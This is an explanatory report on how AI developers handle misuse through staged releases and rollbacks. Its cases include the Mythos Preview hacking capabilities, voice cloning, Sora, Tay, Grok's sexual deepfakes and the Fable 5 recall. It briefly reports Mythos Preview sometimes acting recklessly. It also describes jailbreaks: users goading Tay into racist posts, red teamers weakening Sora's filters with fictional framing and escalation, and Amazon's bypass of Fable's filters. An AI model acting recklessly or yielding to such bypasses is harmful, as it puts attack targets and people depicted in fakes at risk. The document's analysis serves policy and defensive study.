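In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which favored defenders. A month later it had a new model, Mythos Preview, for which this was no longer true. More kinds of people could also misuse the new model, since Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had woken to a complete, working exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete chains of attack.

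It is harder to say whether this was a jump or fast continuous progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking tasks by how many hours they take a human expert, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

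Anthropic had a similar problem with its own index of general ability. It calculated that its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the later one. The evidence is therefore better for an acceleration than for a sudden jump. But even if progress was continuous, a single release made possible a kind of attack that the previous model could barely attempt.

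Anthropic discovered the change in hacking ability by testing Mythos Preview, and there is no sign that it had foreseen the change from monitoring Opus 4.6 users. It had not trained the new model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Experience with an earlier model can help developers decide what to test, but they still need to test the new one.

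### Kinds of misuse

The same kinds of misuse have mostly persisted from one model to the next. OpenAI warned of spam when it announced GPT-2, caught people producing it with GPT-3, and still named phishing and scams among the main forms of misuse in 2025. It feared influence operations in 2019 and was banning accounts for them in 2026. In a comment to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, OpenAI described stopping hackers who had used GPT-4 and another of its hosted models to help with their operations. This persistence is unsurprising, because fraud is profitable whichever tool is used.

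New kinds of misuse have joined the old ones as models have gained abilities. The criminal who extorted money with Claude Code in 2025 depended on a model that could run commands by itself, which GPT-3 could not do. A developer can therefore treat the misuse it saw with its last model as the minimum to expect with the next, and should expect new kinds wherever the new model can do something the old one couldn't.

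### Rates of misuse

There is much less evidence about whether the frequency of misuse carries over. OpenAI published no misuse rates for GPT-3 that anyone could compare with a later model's. Jack Clark, in reflections on GPT-2 that Willison quotes, says people find it hard to predict the scale and severity of future risks, among other things.

The best figures come from Williams and colleagues, whose forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. This suggests many rates change little between successive models, but developers most need to know about the ones that do.

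These figures measure how often a model gives forbidden answers, but the number of people who attempt misuse depends on what they can gain from it. Few criminals would persist with a model that writes a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. The share of Opus 4.6 users who tried to write browser exploits would therefore poorly predict the share who would try with an unrestricted Mythos Preview.

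### Safeguards

How well a safeguard transfers to a new model depends partly on how it works. A classifier that reads only the text of requests can screen them for a new model with little change. Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview with probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Developers generally have to retrain probes for each model. Refusals come from a model's training, so they can become stronger or weaker from one model to the next.

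Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released a week after announcing Mythos Preview, shows this on a small scale. It was about as safe overall as Opus 4.6. It was better at resisting hidden instructions designed to hijack it, but somewhat more inclined to give overly detailed advice about controlled drugs.

Anthropic had planned to try out its new hacking safeguards on a less risky model, and it used Opus 4.7 for this trial. Using a weaker model made the trial safer but less informative. Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training, so skilled attackers had less reason to spend time breaking its filters. The findings about false alarms were more likely to apply to the stronger model, because honest programmers probably send much the same requests to both.

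A safeguard that works equally well on the next model may still not be good enough. If a filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests to both models, the misses will do more damage with the model that can take over a computer. Anthropic made a related point about the rare occasions when Mythos Preview itself acted recklessly. The company judged the model its best-behaved so far and also probably its riskiest in this respect, just as an expert mountain guide can put clients in more danger than a novice by leading them on harder climbs.

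Anthropic now appears unwilling to assume that its safeguards will keep up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could match the pace of development.

### Changes after release

A model's risk can also change without a new release. Developers continue training it, and users can give it better instructions, more computing time or a better *scaffold*, the software that supplies the model with tools and lets it work through a task in steps.

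AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. The first version took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The later version succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain that difference, but the later version also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete. Neither network had active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

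Letting a model use more tokens (words or parts of words that it reads or writes) on each attempt can have a similar effect. In its main hacking tests, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within that limit, and all six every time when the limit was removed. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its network simulations and thought results would probably have kept improving with more. It also used a simple scaffold and expected a stronger one to raise success rates.

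Carlini and colleagues show how much an attacker might gain from repeated attempts. They had Mythos Preview search the operating system OpenBSD for flaws about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. It found several dozen, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. An early user limited to a few runs might find nothing and lead the developer to underestimate what a well-funded group could do with the same model.

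Developers therefore have reason to repeat their tests when they add tools, raise usage limits or cut prices, even if the model is the same. Once they publish a model's weights, though, other people build the scaffolds and choose how much to spend.

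## What happened when voice cloning and realistic video were held back?

Voice cloning allows a rough comparison between developers that withheld a tool and one that did not. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each built a model that can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, but kept it from the public. The startup ElevenLabs let anyone sign up to use one. Realistic video allows no such comparison, but OpenAI released its video generator Sora in stages. It started with a restricted preview, followed by a general release with limits on showing real people, and then a second launch by invitation. OpenAI closed Sora in 2026.

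### ElevenLabs' open beta

ElevenLabs opened its beta on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo. Users could clone a voice from a clean recording more than a minute long. By Sunday 29 January, members of the forum 4chan were posting clips of voices that sounded like celebrities, including one in which a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. Joseph Cox, a reporter at Motherboard, found a link to the beta in one of the posts. The next day ElevenLabs acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases. Fortune (2023) described other fakes that soon followed, including one of Bill Gates saying that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS.

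ElevenLabs' voice cloning service had no safeguards, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). The Verge's reporters used it to make a copy of Joe Biden's voice announce an invasion of Russia. By 1 February, ElevenLabs had announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, launch a tool to detect AI-generated audio, and ban accounts that people reported for harmful content. It had also considered the stricter options of checking identity documents or reviewing every cloning request by hand.

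The public revealed this misuse in less than a week, and ElevenLabs responded within about three days. But the company hardly needed a release to learn that some people would make celebrities appear to say offensive things, since others had been doing this with fake videos for years. The beta also mainly revealed misuse by people who wanted an audience, whereas a fraudster who phones one family in a relative's voice leaves nothing on a forum for reporters to find.

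### The models that Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI withheld

On 16 June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a model it had trained to fill in missing stretches of speech from a transcript and the surrounding audio. Meta shared audio samples and described the method, but withheld the model and its code (SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to The Independent, Meta cited the "potential for misuse and unintended harm" but did not point to specific harms. It said it was not releasing Voicebox "at this time", which left room for a later release.

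Microsoft had already withheld its voice model VALL-E for similar reasons. Its successor, VALL-E 2, matched human recordings on two standard collections of speech. Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* attributes Microsoft's decision not to release it to the risk of misuse. Microsoft called the model purely a research project but suggested it could help people who have lost their speech to conditions such as motor neurone disease, so withholding it also meant forgoing that possible benefit. In July 2026 Microsoft still stated on the model's page that it had no plans to put VALL-E 2 into a product or give the public access.

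OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 but released only part of what it could do. The model can imitate a speaker's voice from a 15-second sample, without being retrained for each new speaker. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles how that speaker would say the given text. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the company used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023 and for a text-to-speech service from November, but only with preset voices based on professional actors.

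In late 2023 OpenAI began letting a few partners use its voice-cloning feature, and on 29 March 2024 it announced the trial in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*. It held back a wide release because of the risks of imitating people's voices, especially in an election year. The partners included an education company and a hospital system, where doctors used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. Partners had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also put a hidden watermark in the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

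Such a trial could reveal very little misuse. The hospital had no reason to impersonate a politician, and although the partners' customers might have had one, they could not clone voices. OpenAI's account of the trial describes several benefits and no misuse. A commentator for GZERO Media argued that OpenAI did not need a limited trial to understand the risks, because criminals were already calling parents with fake voices of children in trouble. That argument is persuasive about the kinds of misuse to expect, but OpenAI could still use the trial to work out how partners should obtain consent.

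OpenAI also wanted to warn people. It had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, and it urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. A bank that took this advice would be safer from any company's cloning tool.

### Did withholding them reduce fraud?

When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, several startups were already selling voice cloning, according to Fortune (2024). New Hampshire authorities were investigating automated calls that imitated Biden's voice and had reached thousands of voters just before the state's presidential primary. OpenAI could not have prevented those calls by withholding Voice Engine.

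Holding back Voice Engine may have prevented some cloning of people with little recorded audio. Voice Engine needed only 15 seconds of audio, while ElevenLabs had asked for more than a minute of clean audio at its launch. That difference hardly affects a president, who has given hours of recorded speeches, but it matters more to a private person whose only public recording is a short video on social media.

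Nobody can tell from fraud statistics alone how much difference withholding made, because investigators would have to know which tool each fraudster used and whether the fraudster would have managed without it. The victim of a scam call may not even know that the voice was artificial. A change in reported voice fraud would therefore not prove that ElevenLabs' open beta had increased it or that the other companies' caution had reduced it.

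Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box saying they had the speaker's permission, according to NBC Miami. Resemble AI required users to record the voice live, but the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Only Descript had a somewhat effective check, which required the speaker to read out a specific consent statement. ElevenLabs' 2023 restrictions had made its users easier to trace through their payments, but a paying customer could still clone a stranger's voice.

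OpenAI moved much more slowly. According to BGR, only a short list of partners could use Voice Engine more than a year after it was announced. The Decoder reported that OpenAI appeared to have replaced it with newer models, which again offered only preset voices. By October 2026 OpenAI was selling voice cloning to customers it approved. It requires a recording of the speaker reading a set sentence of consent, and rejects the request if the voice doesn't match the sample. Each organisation can create up to 20 voices this way. Any customer can have a new voice made from a written description, but OpenAI forbids requests for a named person's voice.

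OpenAI proposed a check on the speaker's consent in March 2024 and eventually required one. But a fraudster can defeat such a check by cloning the victim's voice with another company's service that asks only for a ticked box, then having the clone read the consent sentence.

### Sora before general release

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024. Over the next nine months, just over 300 early users in more than 60 countries sent it over 500,000 requests, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). Red teamers from nine countries also tested more than 15,000 videos between September and December.

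Sora's early users were mostly artists, and they mainly taught OpenAI how to make it more useful. They said the visible watermark interfered with their work, so OpenAI let paying customers download videos without it, though the files still carried hidden data about their origin. This was a reasonable concession to film-makers, but it weakened a safeguard, because people who see a video on social media are unlikely to inspect its hidden data. OpenAI also decided to give artists more freedom with some sensitive subjects than it allowed in ChatGPT.

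OpenAI learned more about misuse from the red teamers. The testers found that a medical or science-fiction setting could weaken the safeguards against sexual content. They also picked the most worrying video from many attempts and used it as the starting point for a worse one that a single request would not have produced. OpenAI added filters in response.

Watching 300 artists was a poor way to find rare misuse. If 1 person in 10,000 would use Sora to defame somebody, and monitoring caught half of them, OpenAI had about a 1.5% chance of seeing even one case. OpenAI did use the artists' prompts in its safety tests, along with the red teamers' attacks and prompts written by GPT-4. It tested its filter for deceptive election videos on about 500 of these artificial prompts, and the filter caught 98% of the deceptive ones. That is a good result, but real propagandists may write different prompts.

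On 26 November 2024, a group of the testers protested by giving the public access to Sora through a page on Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the group accused OpenAI of using unpaid artists for publicity and controlling which videos they could share. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary. According to Quartz, it removed every artist's access about three hours after the leak. It could do this because the testers had leaked a connection to its servers rather than the model itself.

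The pause exposed a weakness in the preview, though it had nothing to do with misuse of the videos. OpenAI had chosen artists and film-makers as testers, and some of them broke the restriction because they objected to how the company treated them. A developer that relies on unpaid volunteers to keep a system private has to vet them and also keep them content.

OpenAI released Sora 13 days later, on 9 December, to paying ChatGPT subscribers aged 18 or over. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), the release left out the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI blocked sexual deepfakes and let only a small group of testers upload pictures of people, while it watched for patterns of misuse. AP reported in *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) that most users could not make videos of people.

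The ten-month delay stopped the public from making fakes with Sora, but people could make them with other tools, so nobody can tell whether the delay reduced the total number of fakes. OpenAI had promised to learn from the small group that could upload pictures of people, but it published no results from that pilot when it launched Sora's successor the following autumn.

### Sora 2 and other people's faces

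Sora 2 came out on 30 September 2025 with an iPhone app for sharing videos. Its *cameo* feature let users record their own likeness and decide who else could put them in a video. OpenAI meant to block videos of all other real people, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). It also barred users from uploading photos that showed a realistic person.

At first people needed an invitation to use the app, but this stage was far larger than the first Sora's preview. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) reports 100,000 downloads on the first day, and *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) reports a million in less than five days. Some of the people who downloaded it were presumably still waiting for an invitation, but the release was probably large enough to reveal rare misuse and to let that misuse spread widely.

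The safeguard failed to enforce a sound rule, and users soon made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. Cranston alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October OpenAI agreed with the union and leading talent agencies to strengthen its guardrails, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

No one would have foreseen this from OpenAI's published tests. Its red teamers had looked at the use of people's likenesses, and its safeguards blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos in a test of sexual content involving a likeness. The other published categories were self-harm, violence, political persuasion, extremism and sexual content without a likeness. OpenAI gave no figure for how often Sora 2 recognised and blocked a real person in an otherwise harmless video.

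OpenAI's own rule led to problems with videos of dead celebrities. *Forgiveness Before Permission* explains that the company allowed these videos, although its system card had mentioned no such exception. Users made many videos of Martin Luther King Jr., some of which showed him using racist language. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of King. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that it did so only after the estate asked.

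OpenAI said there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately control how others use a relative's likeness. King's daughter Bernice replied that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that OpenAI had not made clear who counted as a historical figure, or whether each family would have to apply separately. An estate with lawyers can apply quickly, but other families might not know that the videos exist.

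The first stage of Sora 2 therefore revealed misuse, and OpenAI changed its safeguards. But in both cases OpenAI acted under pressure from the person depicted or their family, after the videos had circulated. A few reviewers could have found the second problem before launch by trying to generate videos of dead celebrities.

These disputes arose only after OpenAI had made likenesses a central feature of the app, which suggests that the stricter limits of December 2024 had prevented some harm. But Sora 2 also produced more realistic videos, added sound and came with a social feed, and these changes may also have contributed to the disputes.

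OpenAI later relaxed one of its limits by letting users upload photos of family and friends if they attested that those people had consented, according to SecurityBrief UK. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reported that these videos faced stricter moderation and always carried a watermark when shared. But the consent check relied on the user's word, much like the boxes users ticked on the voice services.

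On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a great deal of scarce computing power. By January the app had also dropped out of the 100 most downloaded iPhone apps in the US. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the date when outside software would lose access to the model, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI did not present the closure as a response to misuse, so it is not evidence that misuse led the company to withdraw Sora.

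### Protecting people who never signed up

Most victims of voice cloning and fake video never used the tool, so their complaints are a poor measure of misuse. Sora users who had recorded a cameo could see every video that included it, even other people's drafts, and could delete or report it. People without an account had to hear about a video from someone else. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the head of SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that even the owners of films and characters could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). A teacher would be even less likely to find a fake video that pupils share in a private chat.

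Many safeguards also protect famous people better than others. In 2024 OpenAI proposed a "no-go voice list" that would block voices too similar to those of prominent figures. A company can easily add a president to such a list, but it has no recording of the teacher. To protect everyone, it would have to collect the voices or faces of people who want no involvement with the company.

A recorded statement of consent avoids this problem, because the company only has to check that the same person speaks in both recordings. It doesn't need to know who that person is, so the check can protect the teacher as well as the president. The check doesn't work when a user types a celebrity's name and the model produces the face from what it learned in training, because the user has uploaded nothing to compare. The system then has to recognise the celebrity, which it failed to do reliably with Cranston.

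Some harmful videos don't depict an identifiable person. OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, which could belong in a film or accompany a false report of a real event. The video is identical in both cases, so filtering the video itself can't separate the two uses. The developer would also need to see what the user wrote when posting it, which it usually can't do outside its own app.

Closing an AI video service doesn't remove the videos that users have already downloaded and posted on other sites. When OpenAI shut Sora down, civil society critics objected that people harmed by its videos still had no redress, according to a summary of *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026).

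## What do developers do when misuse appears after release?

When misuse appears, a developer can restrict or withdraw what it has released, which is called a *rollback*. For example, ElevenLabs made users pay to clone voices, and OpenAI paused Sora's videos of Martin Luther King Jr. The available measures differ mainly in how many honest users they affect.

The mildest response is to tighten the filter. Everyone keeps access to the product, but it refuses more harmless requests. The developer can also ban the accounts responsible. This doesn't affect other users, but it comes after the harm, and a banned user may return under another name. Requiring payment or proof of identity makes returning harder, but it also shuts out people who can't pay or have good reason to stay anonymous.

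Limiting access by region or age helps a company obey one country's laws or laws that protect children, though users can disguise their location or lie about their age. A more drastic step is to suspend a feature, such as photo editing, while the rest of the product keeps running. The most drastic step is to withdraw the model. This order is approximate, because a filter that blocks every picture of a person has much the same effect as suspending the feature.

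These measures work only if the developer or its partners host the model, because every request then passes through servers they control. A developer that has published the weights can do little more than delete its own download page.

Even on a hosted model, a rollback only affects future requests. It can't delete a picture that thousands of people have saved, return stolen data or make attackers forget a software flaw that the model found for them.

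### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched a Twitter chatbot called Tay that imitated the way young Americans talk and learned partly from the people who talked to it. Within hours, a group of users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, sometimes by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launching it.

No regulator ordered Microsoft to take Tay down, but the posts were public and journalists were already writing about them. Two days later Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised and wrote that the company had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but had overlooked this kind of attack. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing, and took it down again after more embarrassing posts. Tay never returned, and that December Microsoft released a successor, Zo, designed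 to steer away from politics.

### Microsoft's image generator

In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on 4chan and X. One post had more than 47 million views before X removed it. Reporters traced some of the images to a Telegram group whose members had used Microsoft Designer, a free image generator.

By 29 January, about five days after the images began to spread widely on X, Microsoft had tightened Designer's filters. The misuse must have started earlier, so the full delay was longer. Press coverage and public anger seem to have forced the change. Designer stayed available, and Microsoft could not remove the copies on X, which belonged to another company. Users made the images in private, so outsiders could count views on X but not the images Designer had produced. They also had no good way to measure how much misuse the new filters prevented.

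### Grok's image editing

Outsiders could measure the misuse of Grok much better, because the chatbot posted its pictures publicly on X, which is owned by Grok's maker, Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could ask Grok's account to alter somebody's photo, and the account would post the result. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind sexual deepfakes, cites a May 2025 article that already reported that Grok would undress women in this way.

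Requests surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

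The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million in all, a higher estimate partly because it includes men and children. The centre also counted pictures of people in swimwear and did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

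The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the centre estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither estimate covers images people made privately in Grok's own app or on its website.

xAI restricted the feature in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What remained possible |
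|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying users could get images from Grok's account on X | Free users could still edit photos with a separate button on X and in Grok's app and website |
| 14 January | Nobody could ask the account for real people in revealing clothing, and X blocked the feature in places where it was illegal | Grok still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the app and website still made sexual images |
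| By 19 March | Only subscribers could make images in the app and on the website | Subscribers could still make them |

Conger and colleagues found that the paywall greatly reduced the number of images. But xAI was now charging for a feature that people were using to abuse others. The company had another commercial reason to hesitate. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the site's history, but did not mention the images.

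Governments put pressure on xAI between the first two restrictions. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. On 12 January the UK's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January, the day xAI imposed the broader ban on X. The Philippines blocked Grok soon afterwards. All three countries that blocked Grok had restored access by 1 February, after xAI added safeguards or promised to.

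On X, the first effective restriction came two weeks after the surge began and eight months after the first press report. Restrictions on the app and website took longer. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the app was reportedly still undressing real people in images after the January ban. People were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June.

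Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken privacy law, but slower regulators had still not finished by the autumn. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. An EU ban on tools that undress people in images took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed new rules or only had to enforce its existing ones, under which the European Commission was already investigating.

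### The recall of Claude Fable 5

The US government acted much faster against Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June with filters meant to withhold the hacking ability it shares with Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past those filters and told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives this account and adds that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

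On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. A formal Commerce Department order, which arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such restrictions could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

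Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message a minute later, less than five hours after the order arrived.

It was the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Lawyers disagreed about whether the law allowed it. People who use a hosted model never receive its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was very shaky.

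Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The government could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

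### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same things without any bypass. In tests it later listed, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the main findings in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried could reproduce the most serious finding, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

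Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so if one such weakness were enough to justify a recall, nearly all new releases would stop. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

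David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks believed the bypass was serious enough to make Fable usable as a cyber weapon. A White House official said the controls came only "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to a Politico report quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The order cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

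Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives both sides' accounts of the phone calls. Officials complained that the company had dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that in the first call officials demanded it take Fable down without giving any details. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about its finding, so the company probably knew of the weakness before the call.

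Officials also told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking ability. That would be far more serious than what Anthropic described, but the government has published no evidence that it happened. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish how the White House had learned of this, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

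In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

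The published evidence favors Anthropic's view that this bypass gave attackers little. Its comparison shows that weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report, but that alone doesn't prove that Fable would have done no more if someone had used the same bypass on a harder problem. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but only the company and the government seem to have had enough access to check.

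### The price of a tighter filter

Anthropic addresses that worry by deliberately having Fable's filters block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a *safety margin*. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters should reach only those requests. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass got no further than this.

Before Fable returned, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A developer therefore still has to notice people who keep trying. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, so it does not measure how well the classifier would handle a new one.

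The improved classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that people had already complained that the first version of Fable was too restrictive. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because the two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks related to hacking, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four points:

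- Capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public method gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero.

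The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, for example when no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and assign the jailbreak level 0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else could, the jailbreak would have scored highly. If a model did the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero, because ordinary scanning tools detect the flaw.

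If Anthropic is right about what weaker models can do, Amazon's bypass would probably also get level 0, however easy it was to use. The scale therefore relies on the argument that Anthropic had just made to the government. It may still be sound, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little extra harm. But the score depends on which models are used for comparison, and the developer has an interest in finding one that can do the same. Independent assessors would make the scores more credible, but they would need time. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report, while the original deadline was 90 minutes.

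### Speed, pressure and lasting effect

A company can switch off a hosted system within hours, but deciding to do so can take much longer, and the delay has had little to do with how much harm was visible. Anthropic withdrew Fable within three days of release over a bypass that nobody has publicly tied to an attack. xAI left the main feature running on X for eight months after the first report of abuse, and people could still make sexual images elsewhere after researchers had estimated that 23,000 of those already made showed children. Much of the difference comes from the kind of pressure each company faced. The US government could threaten Anthropic with criminal penalties the same day, whereas Ofcom's investigation of Grok was still running after nine months.

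In all four cases, outsiders drew attention to the problem or could see it for themselves. These cases may exaggerate how much developers depend on outsiders, because a company that finds misuse itself can ban the accounts quietly. Anthropic detected the 2025 extortion campaign through its own investigation, and the public learned of it only because the company published a report.

How long a restriction lasted seems to have depended partly on what it cost the developer. Microsoft could abandon Tay, which was an experiment, but Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to make its most powerful public model available again. xAI kept selling image generation to subscribers. Developers can also loosen a filter without announcing it, and outsiders would have to repeat their tests to find out. Anthropic has less freedom to do this with Fable, because the government can bring back the export controls.

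## Has a staged release ever been stopped by what it showed?

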